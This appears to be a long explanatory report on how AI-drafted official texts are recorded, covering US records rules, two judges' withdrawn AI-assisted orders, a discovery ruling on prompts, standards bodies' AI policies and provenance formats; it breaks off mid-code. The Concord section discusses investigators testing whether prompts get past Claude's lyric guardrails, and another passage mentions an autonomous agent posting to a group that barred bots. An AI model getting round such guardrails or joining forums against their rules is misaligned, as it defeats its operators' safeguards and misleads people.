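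Saved prompts are likely to be records if an employee circulates them or uses them for official purposes "other than personal convenience". Material that someone keeps only as a reminder is a personal file. The Archives gives the example of an employee who asks a chatbot about possible topics for a white paper, then changes the focus of the assignment. She doesn't share the answers, use them in her research or save them in an agency system, so they are probably not records, even though she switched on the option to keep them.

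An audit trail of everything an agency's employees do with AI isn't a record under the Federal Records Act merely because it exists. It becomes one if, for example, the security department extracts part of it to investigate someone suspected of misusing the system. An agency could therefore hold a complete log of how its staff drafted a rule and have no duty under the Act to keep it.

A "transitory" record is one that an agency needs for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation. The agency may destroy it as soon as it is no longer needed. An "intermediary" record is one used to create a later record, and the memo allows agencies to destroy it once the later record exists. A model's first draft fits that description well. A finished document follows the normal schedule for its kind, and the use of AI is "secondary".

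The memo's short definition omits a condition in the underlying schedule, which does not allow agencies to treat a record as intermediary if they need it as evidence of decision-making. An official who read only the memo might delete a draft that showed why the agency chose one policy over another, though a careful records officer would keep it.

### One preamble, three attempts

Suppose the water rule is a US federal regulation, and Ana Ruiz has to write its preamble. She makes three attempts with a commercial chatbot.

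1. She pastes in the rule and asks for an explanation of the 72-hour limit. The model writes that early warnings save lives, which is an argument for starting the clock at detection.
2. She adds the industry submission and asks for reasons to start at confirmation. The model writes four pages, mostly about what false alarms cost utilities.
3. She asks for a shorter version about public trust instead of cost. The model writes that repeated false alarms would teach people to ignore warnings.

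Ruiz saves the third version on the agency's server, rewrites two paragraphs in a new copy and emails that copy to her supervisor, Tom Berg. Berg adds comments, Ruiz deals with them, and the head of the agency signs the rule.

| Material | Likely status under the memo | Must the agency keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| The three prompts, still on the chatbot's platform | Probably not records | No |
| The first two outputs, also on the platform | Probably not records | No |
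| The third output, as saved on the server | A record, probably intermediary | Only until the edited draft exists |
| The edited draft with Berg's comments | A record, because Ruiz circulated it | Yes, for as long as the agency's schedule requires |
| A log of her session | Not a record unless the agency captures and uses it | No |
| The industry submission | A record, because the agency received it as a public comment | Yes |
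| The final preamble and the signed rule | Records | Yes |

The third prompt is the hardest to classify. Ruiz used its result in official business, which suggests that the prompt is a record, but the memo's examples of prompts that are likely to be records are all ones that someone saved in an agency system. A records officer could reasonably decide either way.

Three years later, after people have fallen ill, a reviewer opens the file. The signed rule shows who approved it and on what stated grounds. Berg's comments show that a person checked the preamble, but not whether he knew a model had written most of it. The reviewer cannot find out which passages came from AI, which system produced them, what Ruiz told it, or what she changed and rejected. The reviewer can therefore answer one of the five questions fully and another partly, but not the other three.

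Even the answer to the fifth question is misleading. The agency's stated reason is public trust, and a court would judge the rule on that basis. The file does not show that the first explanation supported the opposite conclusion, or that the industry's costs came before public trust. If Ruiz had chosen public trust because the agency head asked for it, the reviewer would not know that either.

Some of this material might survive because an agency that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, and almost any controversial rule attracts a lawsuit. But Ruiz may have deleted her chats months before anyone threatened to sue. The cover notice, the National Archives' *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (2026), states that the guidance does not deal with electronic evidence for lawsuits (e-discovery). Private litigants face related disputes over whether they must hand over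 their prompts.

### Critics of the memo and the case for its limits

*Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) argues that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their exchanges with AI. Marcum (2026) adds that the public apparently had no chance to comment on the policy.

The worked case supports the first criticism. Ruiz did nothing improper, yet the most revealing material was never a record. An official who wanted to hide something would only have to leave the conversation on the vendor's platform and copy out the finished text. The House of Commons keeps no record of whether its clerks use Copilot on an amendment, but the gap in US records is stranger because a federal statute requires agencies to document how they form their policies.

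There are also good reasons for the memo's limits, one of which is the volume of prompts. According to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, AI tools had over 3.4 million users across the government in May 2026. If each entered one prompt per working day, agencies would collect some 850 million a year, most of them about routine matters such as spreadsheet formulas. Agencies would have to store the prompts, protect the personal data in them and search them whenever a FOIA request came in.

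Another reason is consistency with the older rules. Federal regulations have long treated rough notes and preliminary drafts as records only if the writer circulated them for official purposes and they contain unique information that helps explain a decision. An official who tries out three openings on a notepad can throw away two of them. It would be strange to require the same official to keep all three because a chatbot was involved. The Archives must also follow the Act's definition, which covers only material an agency has preserved or has reason to preserve.

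But a prompt can be more like an instruction to a colleague than a rough note. If Ruiz had emailed a junior colleague, "Give me reasons to start at confirmation," she would have circulated the instruction to another employee, and the agency would probably have had to keep the email. If she sends the same words to a chatbot, she hasn't circulated them to anyone. The older rule treated circulation as a sign that a piece of writing had been used for official work. That was reasonable when only people could act on an instruction, but it is much less reasonable when a model can write the preamble.

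The volume argument is also weaker for regulations than for AI use in general. Agencies issue only a few thousand final rules a year, and they already open a docket, a public file, for each one. Keeping the sessions behind those rules would mean storing only a tiny share of the 850 million prompts. At least one state, North Carolina, asks for much more. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* treats officials' prompts there as subject to retention rules, like other public records. The dispute has also reached the White House, which has its own records statute. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of the president's AI use.

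Agencies can act without a change in the law. The memo tells them to treat material as a record if they decide they need it for legal or business reasons. In its FOIA example, an agency may require staff who use AI to search for documents to save their prompts in the case file, in case it later has to explain the search to a court. An agency that expects to defend a rule in court could likewise require Ruiz to save her prompts.

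## Court orders drafted with AI, and a ruling on disclosing prompts

Courts also issue binding texts. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew error-filled orders that their staff had prepared with help from AI tools. Neither judge mentioned AI when withdrawing the order. In October, they explained what had happened after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask.

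### The two orders

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors who accuse the drug company CorMedix of misleading them. On 22 July the company's lawyers sent the court a list of the opinion's mistakes, which Grassley (2025) summarises in a letter to the judge. The opinion quoted one defendant as saying that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", but the source it cited contained no such statement. It also attributed quotations to court decisions that do not contain them, and got the outcomes of some cases backwards. On 23 July Neals told the clerk to remove the opinion, which he said the court had "entered in error". A new opinion on 19 August reached the same result.

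On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban on some action while a case proceeds, in a lawsuit between a teachers' federation and state officials. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the statute and referred to sworn declarations by people who appeared nowhere in the file. The defendants asked for a correction, and a new order replaced the first on 23 July. The ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame* reports that litigants also wanted to know how the mistakes had happened. In an order of 1 August, Wingate called the mistakes "clerical".

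Copies of an order can stay in circulation after a court withdraws it. Above the Law reports that shareholders in a lawsuit involving another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had already cited the CorMedix opinion as persuasive precedent.

### What the dockets showed and what the letters added

The letter from CorMedix's lawyers did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*, and neither did Neals's order withdrawing the opinion. An unnamed source told Reuters that a temporary assistant had used an AI tool, but the judge did not confirm this until October.

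Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and against an unwritten chambers policy. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. Both said that drafts normally go through several levels of review, but that an early draft had reached the docket without that review.

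| Question | What the court put on the docket | What the judges' letters added |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI system helped? | Nothing | ChatGPT (Neals), Perplexity (Wingate) |
| What did staff use it for? | Nothing | Legal research (Neals), drafting from docket material (Wingate) |
| What did they ask, and what did it answer? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who checked the draft? | Nothing | Neither draft went through the usual review |
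| Who approved it? | The judge's name | Nothing on who posted it, or whether the judge had read or signed it |

Grassley had asked Neals for the tool's version, precisely how staff had used it and the cause of each misstatement. Neals's reply named the tool but gave no version and did not go through the errors one by one. Legal research with ChatGPT could explain the false quotations from court decisions. It less obviously explains the invented statements attributed to CorMedix, which concern the facts of the case. The intern may have asked ChatGPT about those too, or a person may have made the mistake. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* says that staff of both judges used AI to draft the orders, which goes further than Neals's reply.

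Both judges said they had removed the orders from public view to keep people, particularly those without lawyers, from relying on them. That reason supports marking an order as withdrawn more strongly than it supports hiding it. Grassley complained that the August opinion did not mention the first one. Neals answered by quoting a footnote that says the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and later withdrew it, but the quoted footnote mentions neither AI nor the errors. The clerks' offices keep copies of the originals under their retention rules, and both orders also remain as exhibits that the parties attached to filings.

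### What a judge's name on an order shows

Grassley told the Senate that it ultimately did not matter whether an intern or a clerk had caused the errors. Judges issue orders in their own names, he said, and "The buck stops with them." He is right that a judge must answer for an order, just as a kernel developer who signs off on a patch must answer for it, but a name on an order or a patch does not show that the person examined the text.

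The committee says the judges approved the orders, but the judges do not confirm this in their letters. Wingate also wrote that a law clerk entered the 23 July order granting the request for a correction. He may well have approved it first, but the docket entry would look the same either way.

Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, told the ABA Journal that most judges discuss each issue with a clerk, who then writes a first draft. In her own chambers, she reviewed that draft very carefully and often edited it heavily. An order would go out under the judge's name whether or not anyone had checked it.

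A judge who checks only some of a draft's citations can miss false ones. If two of 30 citations are false and the judge looks up ten at random before signing, the chance of missing both is (20/30) × (19/29), or about 44%. The signature would not show whether the judge had looked up ten citations, all 30, or none.

Wingate's new procedure will leave better evidence. A second law clerk must independently review every draft before it reaches him, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. A later reviewer could see from the printouts that somebody had retrieved the cases, but not that anyone had checked the quotations against them. Printing the cases would not have exposed the false parties and declarations in his order, which have to be checked against the case file. Neals has put in writing his ban on using AI for research and drafting,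 and has strengthened his review policy. Both judges use citation-checking software that includes AI, and both say their clerks verify its results.

Judges' use of AI is no longer unusual. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 replied. PYMNTS's *Study Finds 60% of Federal Judges Incorporate AI in Court Work* (2026) gives the main result in its headline, but the 60% can only be a share of those who replied, or about 67 judges. Those interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. The figure also doesn't measure how carefully anyone checks the output. A court could test that by planting false citations in practice drafts and counting how many its reviewers catch.

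### What the judiciary has asked of courts since

The federal judiciary sent interim guidance to all its courts on 31 July 2025, eight days after the two withdrawals. In a letter to Grassley, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described its main points:

- Courts should not delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI.
- Users should review and independently verify everything an AI system produces.
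- Users, and those who approve the use of AI, are accountable for the resulting work.
- Users should consider whether to disclose the use of AI, and to whom.

The last point lets users decide whether to disclose AI use, and the letter describes no duty to keep prompts or record AI help in the case file. Even if Wingate's clerk had followed the guidance and caught every error, the file might not show that Perplexity was used.

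More than a year later, this guidance was still provisional. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), relaying a September Reuters report, says the judiciary's AI task force had identified over 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, with more expected within a year. The judiciary never published the 2025 guidance. Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, according to a judge quoted in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

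California's state courts have a firmer model. The policy outlined in California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025) requires a disclosure or watermark on work provided to the public if AI generated a substantial portion of it. Some federal judges also hold lawyers to a stricter standard than the guidance sets for judges. Judge Cronan in New York requires lawyers to disclose any AI use and to certify that they "personally reviewed the filing for accuracy". Grassley urged judges to hold themselves to the same standard. Such a certificate can be false, but the signer has explicitly claimed to have checked the text, which a signature alone does not do.

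### The order to produce unsuccessful prompts

Neither judge's letter included any prompts. On 18 December 2025, however, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ordered one side in a California copyright case, *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, to hand over many of its prompts, including those that had failed. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) presents the ruling as a warning to company lawyers.

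Music publishers accuse Anthropic of infringing their copyright in song lyrics. Their investigators had prompted Claude to see whether it would reproduce lyrics, and Anthropic wanted all the prompts and outputs. The publishers replied that the work-product doctrine protected this material. The doctrine shields material prepared for a lawsuit, and almost absolutely protects material that reveals a lawyer's thinking. A party can lose the protection by relying on the material in court.

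According to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic’s Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026), the publishers planned to have witnesses testify that they could still use prompts that "anyone could do" to get lyrics out of Claude after Anthropic had added guardrails. Van Keulen reasoned that Anthropic could not test this claim without comparing the successful prompts with the unsuccessful ones. It needed to know whether the investigators had used tricks to get round the guardrails, and whether ordinary users would write such prompts. But she held that the loss of protection should go no further than fairness required, so she treated each kind of material differently.

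| Material | What the publishers had to produce |
|---|---|
| Prompts that investigators and client witnesses used after the lawsuit began | All of them, with the outputs |
| Prompts that lawyers wrote and gave to those people to use | All of them, with the outputs |
| Lawyers' prompts that those people did not use | Nothing |
| Prompts from the investigation before the lawsuit | Counts of successes and failures |

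Van Keulen treated the earlier investigation differently because the publishers meant to use it mainly to show that lyrics were easy to get and that Anthropic had infringed wilfully. She thought the wording of failed prompts mattered less for that purpose than the fact that some prompts had worked. She still required counts, because a party "supplying the numerator" must let its opponent discover the denominator. Cox and Dabdoub do not mention that she refused to order production of the earlier prompts, so their account makes the ruling look somewhat broader than it is.

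### One saved answer out of twenty

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) defends the ruling by contrasting an investigator who succeeds with 1% of prompts and one who succeeds with all of them. The same problem could arise in a dispute over the water regulator's rule. Suppose a witness for the utility testifies that a chatbot reads "confirming contamination" as requiring a second test, and produces one saved answer. The witness had in fact asked 20 times:

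| Prompt | Times asked | Answers requiring a second test |
|---|---|---|
| "What does 'confirming contamination' mean in this rule?" | 16 | 1 |
| "Explain why 'confirming contamination' requires a second test." | 4 | 4 |

The saved answer alone suggests that the chatbot supports the utility's reading. The counts show that only five of the 20 answers did. Only the full set shows that four of those five came from a prompt that assumed the conclusion, and that the neutral question produced the utility's reading once in 16 attempts. The counts can show that the answer was rare, but the regulator's lawyers would need the wording of the prompts to show why it appeared.

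A signed log of the one saved attempt would not show the other 19, as with Vogt's deleted session. The order in *Concord* addresses this by covering the whole investigation after the lawsuit began, but it works only if the witness kept the failed attempts. Such an order would not normally cover a law clerk's session with Perplexity, because no party offers that session as evidence.

### Privilege, burden and candour

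According to *Anthropic Seeks Music Publishers' Claude IP Testing Data* (Atkins, 2025), the publishers called Anthropic's request an overbroad third attempt to get past work-product protection. Some precedent supported them. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), another California copyright case, OpenAI requested all the plaintiffs' prompts, including unhelpful ones. The court held that lawyers' prompts can reveal their thinking about how to question an AI system, as Inside Class Actions explains. The *Concord* ruling follows that principle where a lawyer has not shared the prompts.

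People who consult a chatbot on their own have less protection. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a New York judge ruled that a fraud defendant could not withhold documents he had made with Claude and later sent to his lawyers. No lawyer had directed the work, and Claude's terms did not promise confidentiality.

Cost is a more practical objection. Cox and Dabdoub point out that prompts may be scattered across personal devices, browser histories and vendors' logs, and that disputes over them cause delay and can affect settlements. This is a serious problem for a company that has to reconstruct years of casual use, but much less so for a planned investigation, where staff can use one account and save every attempt from the start.

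The effect on candour is harder to avoid. An investigator who knows that the other side will read every failed prompt has a reason to try fewer, and may miss something important. The ruling may also encourage lawyers to experiment before involving witnesses. A lawyer could try 1,000 prompts in private, find one that works and give only that one to the investigator, who runs it ten times and gets lyrics each time. The investigator's record would then be complete but show no failures. Anthropic's lawyers could ask where the prompt came from, but the other 999 would probably stay protected.

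## How standards bodies record AI-drafted text

Many more people usually review a technical standard than a judge's order before it takes effect, and standards bodies record many of their objections. A standard is an agreed specification, such as the method browsers use to encrypt traffic or the tests a water monitor must pass. Most standards are voluntary until a law or contract cites them. The water regulator might accept readings only from monitors that meet a certain standard, and utilities would write that standard into their purchase contracts. Internet standards are not laws, but many regulations cite, incorporate or rely on them, according to *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), a blog post from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry.

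### Open archives and closed committees

The IETF, which sets internet standards, works in public. Anyone can submit a proposal, called an Internet-Draft, which carries its authors' names. Each revision gets a new version number, and old versions stay online even after a draft lapses. Participants debate drafts at meetings and on publicly archived mailing lists. As Nottingham explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, slides for a July 2026 meeting, a working group's chairs declare consensus rather than counting votes, and nothing is final until a "Last Call" for objections from the whole IETF. The steering group, the IESG, then decides whether to approve the draft as an RFC, the IETF's term for a published document.

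ISO and IEC, which publish international standards for most other industries, have national standards bodies as members. Experts write a draft, and the members comment on it and later vote on a revised version. Under the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, that version passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A vote against doesn't count unless the member gives technical reasons. The committee records every comment in a table, with the country that made it, the clause it concerns, the change requested and the committee's response. The published standard names the committee but not the experts who wrote it.

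The ISO and IEC tables are tidier than an IETF mailing list, where the answer to a comment may be deep in a long thread or no one may have answered it. The IESG (2024) restated how authors should handle comments and credit the people who make them. But anyone can search the IETF's archive, whereas ISO and IEC circulate their drafts and tables mainly to members. Similar secrecy in Europe has led to a complaint. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman questions Commission’s lack of transparency* reports that in September 2025 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how European standards bodies write AI standards for the European Commission. Those bodies don't have to publish the minutes of their meetings with the Commission.

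### The rules on AI drafting

ISO used to ban text and images made by generative AI from all its content. IEC and ISO relaxed the ban in version 2.0 of their joint guidance for technical committees, which ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) announced on 29 June. What participants may do now depends on who supplied the tool:

| Task | Tool the participant found | Tool licensed by a national member | Tool licensed by ISO or IEC |
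|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming and research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Editing the text of a draft | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Translating a draft | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Recording or transcribing a meeting | No | Yes | Yes |

"Maybe" means the answer may depend on pilot projects and later decisions. The guidance's list has no entry for writing a new requirement from scratch, but the main text appears to allow it with an approved tool.

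Participants must check what an approved tool produces, and they may not use AI as a substitute for attending or making decisions. The guidance lists transparency as a principle but includes no instruction to tell the committee when AI wrote or edited a passage. Participants who used an approved chatbot have no reason to hide it, but nobody asks them, and those who used an unapproved one have a good reason to keep quiet because they broke the rules. ISO and IEC could probably log the use of their own tools easily, but the guidance has no provision for this.

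The IETF had no policy on AI drafting as of August 2026. The closest thing is a discussion paper by Farrell and Feng (2026), *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions*, which has no official standing. They wrote it after one of them used AI to express his ideas in English on a mailing list and the other recognised the style and stopped reading. They concluded that the IETF lacked shared norms and should develop guidelines. Their paper covers emails, slides and online comments but leaves out Internet-Drafts and RFCs, because the IETF's copyright and patent rules also apply there. Those rules determine who has rights in a text, not whether a person wrote it.

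Farrell and Feng do show how an Internet-Draft can disclose AI use. In their acknowledgements, they state that Feng used a personal AI agent called Odyssey and that Farrell used no AI. They also identify who wrote the main sections, so a later reader can tell which sections the agent may have influenced.

*Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026), a note by the Advisory Board of the web standards body W3C, treats AI use as a personal choice and holds each person responsible for their own output. The board published the note on 24 March, but neither W3C nor its members have endorsed it. Two weeks later, the chairs of W3C's Credentials Community Group told participants that there were no current rules (quoted in Herman, 2026). They suggested several interim rules, including one that would allow AI in specifications if contributors disclosed it and a person approved the result.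 The group already barred bots from its mailing list, but *Directional Judgement and Computational Synthesis* (Dorn, 2026) describes an autonomous agent called Morrow taking part there directly. Daniel Hardman, a participant, objected mainly that the person behind the agent was hiding, so the others had nobody to hold accountable.

Long (2026) told the same group that contributors should disclose any AI help beyond language correction, and suggested marking the degree of help with simple stamps modelled on Creative Commons licence icons. Others doubt that labels would work. Farrell and Feng record one IETF participant's comparison of them to cookie banners, which are so common that people ignore them.

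IEEE, the engineers' association, has a detailed AI disclosure rule that covers articles but not standards. IEEE (2025) requires authors to name the AI system, identify the sections where they used it and describe how much it did. IEEE SA (2025), the association's standards arm, lets officers use approved AI software to transcribe standards meetings. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, revised its rules on 1 September 2026. Its list of changes (ETSI, 2026) includes shorter voting procedures and new ways to report misconduct, but nothing about AI.

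ESTA, which writes standards for entertainment technology, has the strictest policy. On 28 January 2026, ESTA (2026) banned participants from using AI to write drafts, form opinions on them or justify votes. They may not even give a published ESTA standard to an AI system.

### Copyright, patents and confidential drafts

ISO and IEC sell their standards, and their guidance mostly covers what people put into AI tools. Participants must not give copyrighted, confidential or personal material to an unlicensed tool. National members that license a tool must ensure that nobody will use the material to train models. The W3C Advisory Board also warns against giving members' confidential information to AI systems, particularly free ones. The IETF has less to protect because its drafts are public from the start.

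Rights in a model's output are a harder problem. IETF contributors give the organisation rights to publish and adapt their text, and the IESG (2025) reaffirmed that they can withhold the right to adapt it only in narrow circumstances. But contributors can't grant rights they don't have. In *AI disclosure* (2026), a thread on an IETF mailing list, John Levine recalled that engineers once legally copied the functions of IBM's PC software by working in "clean rooms", without looking at the original. He asked whether training a model on a work connects the two closely enough to make the model's output a copy. If a court ever rules that it does, the IETF will have no list of the RFCs that contain AI-written text.

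IETF participants must also disclose relevant patents they know of that they or their employers own. If a model suggests a method that another company has patented, the participant has no duty to report the patent and probably doesn't know it exists. An engineer who had taken the idea from a competitor's product would at least know where it came from. The ISO and IEC guidance on AI doesn't mention patents, although both organisations have a separate patent policy.

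### One requirement, ten years later

Mei Tanaka works for a company that makes water monitors. In 2026 she asks an approved AI tool for a requirement that would reduce false alarms. It writes: "The monitor shall raise an alarm after three consecutive readings above the limit." She proposes this sentence to an ISO committee. Pierre Laurent, who works for a French utility, objects that the monitors take one reading an hour, so the alarm would come two hours after the first high reading. The committee changes "three" to "two" and the members adopt the standard.

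In 2036 contamination reaches a town in short bursts. High readings alternate with normal ones for nine days, and no alarm sounds because there are never two high readings in a row.

The IETF doesn't write standards for water monitors, but it could put the same sentence into a protocol for sensor alarms. The table shows what a reviewer could find in each case, assuming the files survive and Tanaka did not mention the AI tool.

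| Reviewer's question | IETF | ISO |
|---|---|---|
| Which words did AI produce? | No record | No record |
| What did Tanaka ask for? | No record | No record |
| What did people change? | "Three" became "two" between two public versions | The same change, in drafts held by the committee |
| Who checked the text? | Laurent and anyone else who wrote to the list, by name | France and other countries that commented |
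| Who approved it, and why? | The chairs' declaration, the IESG's decision and the public discussion | The members' votes and the response to each comment |

The IETF reviewer could find all this in an afternoon without asking permission. At ISO, the reviewer would need help from a national member or the power to demand documents. The French comment might be one row of the table, with "Accepted" as the whole response. If the committee recorded the meeting where it discussed the delay, the recording is probably gone, because the guidance recommends destroying recordings and transcripts once the minutes are approved. Neither archive would contain the model's original answer, so any edits Tanaka made to it before proposing the sentence would be lost too.

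### Objections and authorship

Arguably, the reviewer has the records that matter most. A standard gets its authority from giving the people who might have to live with it a chance to object and an answer to their objections. Laurent's objection would have been just as good if Tanaka had written "three" herself. Readers can learn from that objection why the number is two, which they couldn't learn from a note that AI drafted the sentence. A record of objections also doesn't depend on people admitting that they used AI, which kernel contributors often failed to do.

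This argument works for the number of readings but not for the word "consecutive", which caused the harm. Nobody objected to that word, so neither archive contains a reason for it. Authorship matters most for words like this, which a committee passes without considering them. Tanaka may have chosen it because air bubbles often cause single high readings, or the model may have added it without her noticing. As with "confirming" in the water rule, only a session log could show which happened.

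The argument also becomes weaker when AI writes the objections and the answers. A participant in the IETF thread *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups* complained that a model can produce a reply in seconds, while reviewers have limited time. Nottingham describes groups flooded with AI-generated drafts and long AI-assisted messages. If one person's agent sent twelve messages in favour of three readings, a reviewer might mistake them for broad support. ISO and IEC are better protected against this because each country has one vote, however many comments it sends. But a committee secretary could have a model fill in the responses to 400 comments, giving a plausible reason in every row even where nobody had discussed the comment. This would mislead a reviewer more than a bare "Not accepted", which gives no reason.

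Careful use of AI can also distort an objection. Feng, who is not a native English speaker, reports that AI drafts tend to hedge and understate his position, so he corrects them, sometimes over several rounds. If Laurent wrote in French that the delay was unacceptable, an AI translation might say that the committee could wish to consider the delay. Without AI tools, though, Laurent might not have objected at all. APNIC's post makes a similar case for AI help, since people in internet governance do nearly all their work in English.

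ESTA permanently dismisses a comment or vote, subject to appeal, if it finds "AI fingerprints" in the comment or in the reasons for the vote. It looks for them with human readers and detection software, and asks the person for an explanation. But an objection can be right even if AI wrote it, and a detector as error-prone as the paragraph test on British parliamentary texts would wrongly flag about six of 200 human-written comments. ESTA would then have to rely on the explanations and appeals to avoid dismissing them.

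Some objections may never reach the archive. Nottingham has built a tool that lets a language model search IETF records, and one of his sample questions is which objections a proposal is likely to meet. Had Tanaka used such a tool, it might have predicted Laurent's complaint, and she could have changed "three" to "two" before anyone saw the draft. The committee would have reached the same requirement sooner, but the reviewer in 2036 would find no discussion of the delay that was the reason for the number.

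## Provenance standards for documents and the EU's labelling rule

ISO doesn't ask its committees to record AI drafting, but its draft standard ISO 22144 would let a document carry such a record inside its own file. The draft describes Content Credentials, a format that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed mainly for photos and video. C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of it. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI companies to mark what their systems generate and, in some cases, publishers to label it.

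### How a Content Credential works

Suppose Ana Ruiz uses DraftModel 2, through an online service called DraftService, to write a 200-word paragraph of the water rule. The paragraph tells operators to notify the authority within 72 hours of "detecting" contamination. If DraftService supports C2PA, it does four things:

1. It writes *assertions*, which are statements about the text. Some record actions, such as creating or editing, and others record sources, which C2PA calls ingredients.
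2. It computes a hash of the text and stores it as another assertion, which ties the record to this exact wording.
3. It collects the assertions in a *claim*, which lists each one with its own hash and names the software that made the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a key whose certificate identifies DraftService.

The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest. In simplified form, Ana's would look like this:

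```
assertions
  action:     c2pa.created, by generative AI (DraftModel 2)
  ingredient: the prompt
  text hash:  9be24c
claim
  made by DraftService; lists the three assertions and their hashes
signature
  DraftService, 10 November 2026, 14:30
```

When a program later opens the text, it repeats the calculations. If the text has changed, it no longer matches the text hash. If an assertion has changed, it no longer matches the claim, and if the claim has changed, the signature is no longer valid.

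According to C2PA, tools can record prompts, reference images and settings as inputs, so a manifest could show what Ana told the model. But DraftService could leave these out and still produce a valid manifest.

C2PA labels the origin of content with terms from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. One term covers media made by a generative model, and another covers composites with at least one part made by such a model. Tools can apply an AI label to each action separately, so a manifest can distinguish a person's original from a later AI edit. The manifest shows which part of the file an action changed only if the tool records it. Without that detail, a "composite" label on a two-hundred-page regulation would not show which parts came from a model, a problem the kernel's old tag also had on large commits.

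### What a valid signature proves

According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, validation shows that the assertions belong to the file, are well formed and have not been tampered with, but does not show whether they are good or bad. A valid manifest on Ana's paragraph therefore proves that someone with DraftService's key signed these statements about this text.

The statements in a signed manifest may be false, as with a signed Git commit, and the signer may never have read the text. For example, if Ana retypes the model's paragraph in a word processor that supports C2PA, the word processor will sign a manifest that records a person as the document's creator.

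C2PA (2025) sets requirements for the file format and for the programs that create and check credentials, but does not define how companies implement them, so what a record shows depends heavily on the tool that makes it. A reviewer would need to know when a particular word processor records an edit as a person's work, for example whether it does so when someone accepts an AI suggestion with one keystroke.

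Dates are easier to establish. A manifest can include a time-stamp from a trusted service, which C2PA describes as "proof of existence". A reviewer could use the time-stamp to show that the word "confirming" was in the draft before the minister received any advice about false alarms.

### From a chatbot to the official gazette

C2PA's support for text is newer than its support for images. C2PA (2026) published version 2.3 of the specification in January and has since published version 2.4. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library, implements version 2.4's three methods for text. Plain text can carry the manifest as invisible characters, HTML can carry it in a tag, and other structured formats can carry it in a block such as a comment. A publisher can also keep the manifest in a separate repository.

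The specification already allows manifests in PDFs, and ISO has a separate project, ISO 32008, to standardise this. ISS's *Authenticity of information*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, shows comments on its committee draft closed in August 2025. The main standard, ISO 22144, is further along. DIN's *Authenticity of information* lists it as a committee draft, but ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* records a vote on the next stage, a draft international standard. ASIS&T, an association of information scientists, voted no. It thought the technical details were fine but wanted ISO to check which versions of other standards the draft cited.

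The table follows Ana's paragraph after DraftService exports it as plain text with a manifest.

| Step | With ordinary software | With software that supports C2PA throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Ana copies it into a word processor | The invisible characters may survive | A new manifest lists the paragraph as an ingredient |
| A lawyer changes "detecting" to "confirming" | The old hash no longer matches | The new manifest records an edit by a person |
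| The gazette converts the document to PDF and XML | The manifest probably disappears | Each new file gets a manifest that refers to the earlier ones |

The library's developers say that the invisible characters survive copying and pasting. But Ana could leave them behind by copying only part of the text, and a program that cleans up unusual characters would delete them. Even if they survive, a checking program would have to find DraftService's exact paragraph in a forty-page document, because DraftService computed the hash from that paragraph alone.

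After the lawyer's edit, the program can show that the text has changed, but not whether the lawyer changed one word or all 200, because a hash doesn't contain the text that produced it. Software that supports C2PA would record that a person edited an AI draft, but a reviewer would still need a copy of the draft to find out that the model had written "detecting".

The gazette may well sign its own PDF, but that signature would prove nothing about Ana, the model or the lawyer. The reviewer could trace the paragraph to its origin only if every program along the way supported C2PA and nobody had retyped the text.

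### Akoma Ntoso and the history of a law

Legal publishers have their own formats for recording how a text changed. Many publish laws in XML, which uses tags to label each part of a document. One XML format, Akoma Ntoso, began as a United Nations project for African parliaments. OASIS, a standards consortium, adopted it as an international standard in 2018. The EU's institutions have their own version, and the UK's official legislation website offers acts in the format.

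Akoma Ntoso separates the law itself from each version of its wording and from each file that contains a version. Each level has its own author and date, so a reviewer can distinguish the parliament that passed an act from the office that later prepared the electronic file.

Suppose the reporting duty is section 14 of an act, and a later act replaced "detecting" with "confirming". The published file might contain the following, in simplified form:

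```
<act>
  <meta>
    <FRBRauthor href="#parliament"/>
    <lifecycle source="#gazette">
      <eventRef date="2026-03-10" type="generation"/>
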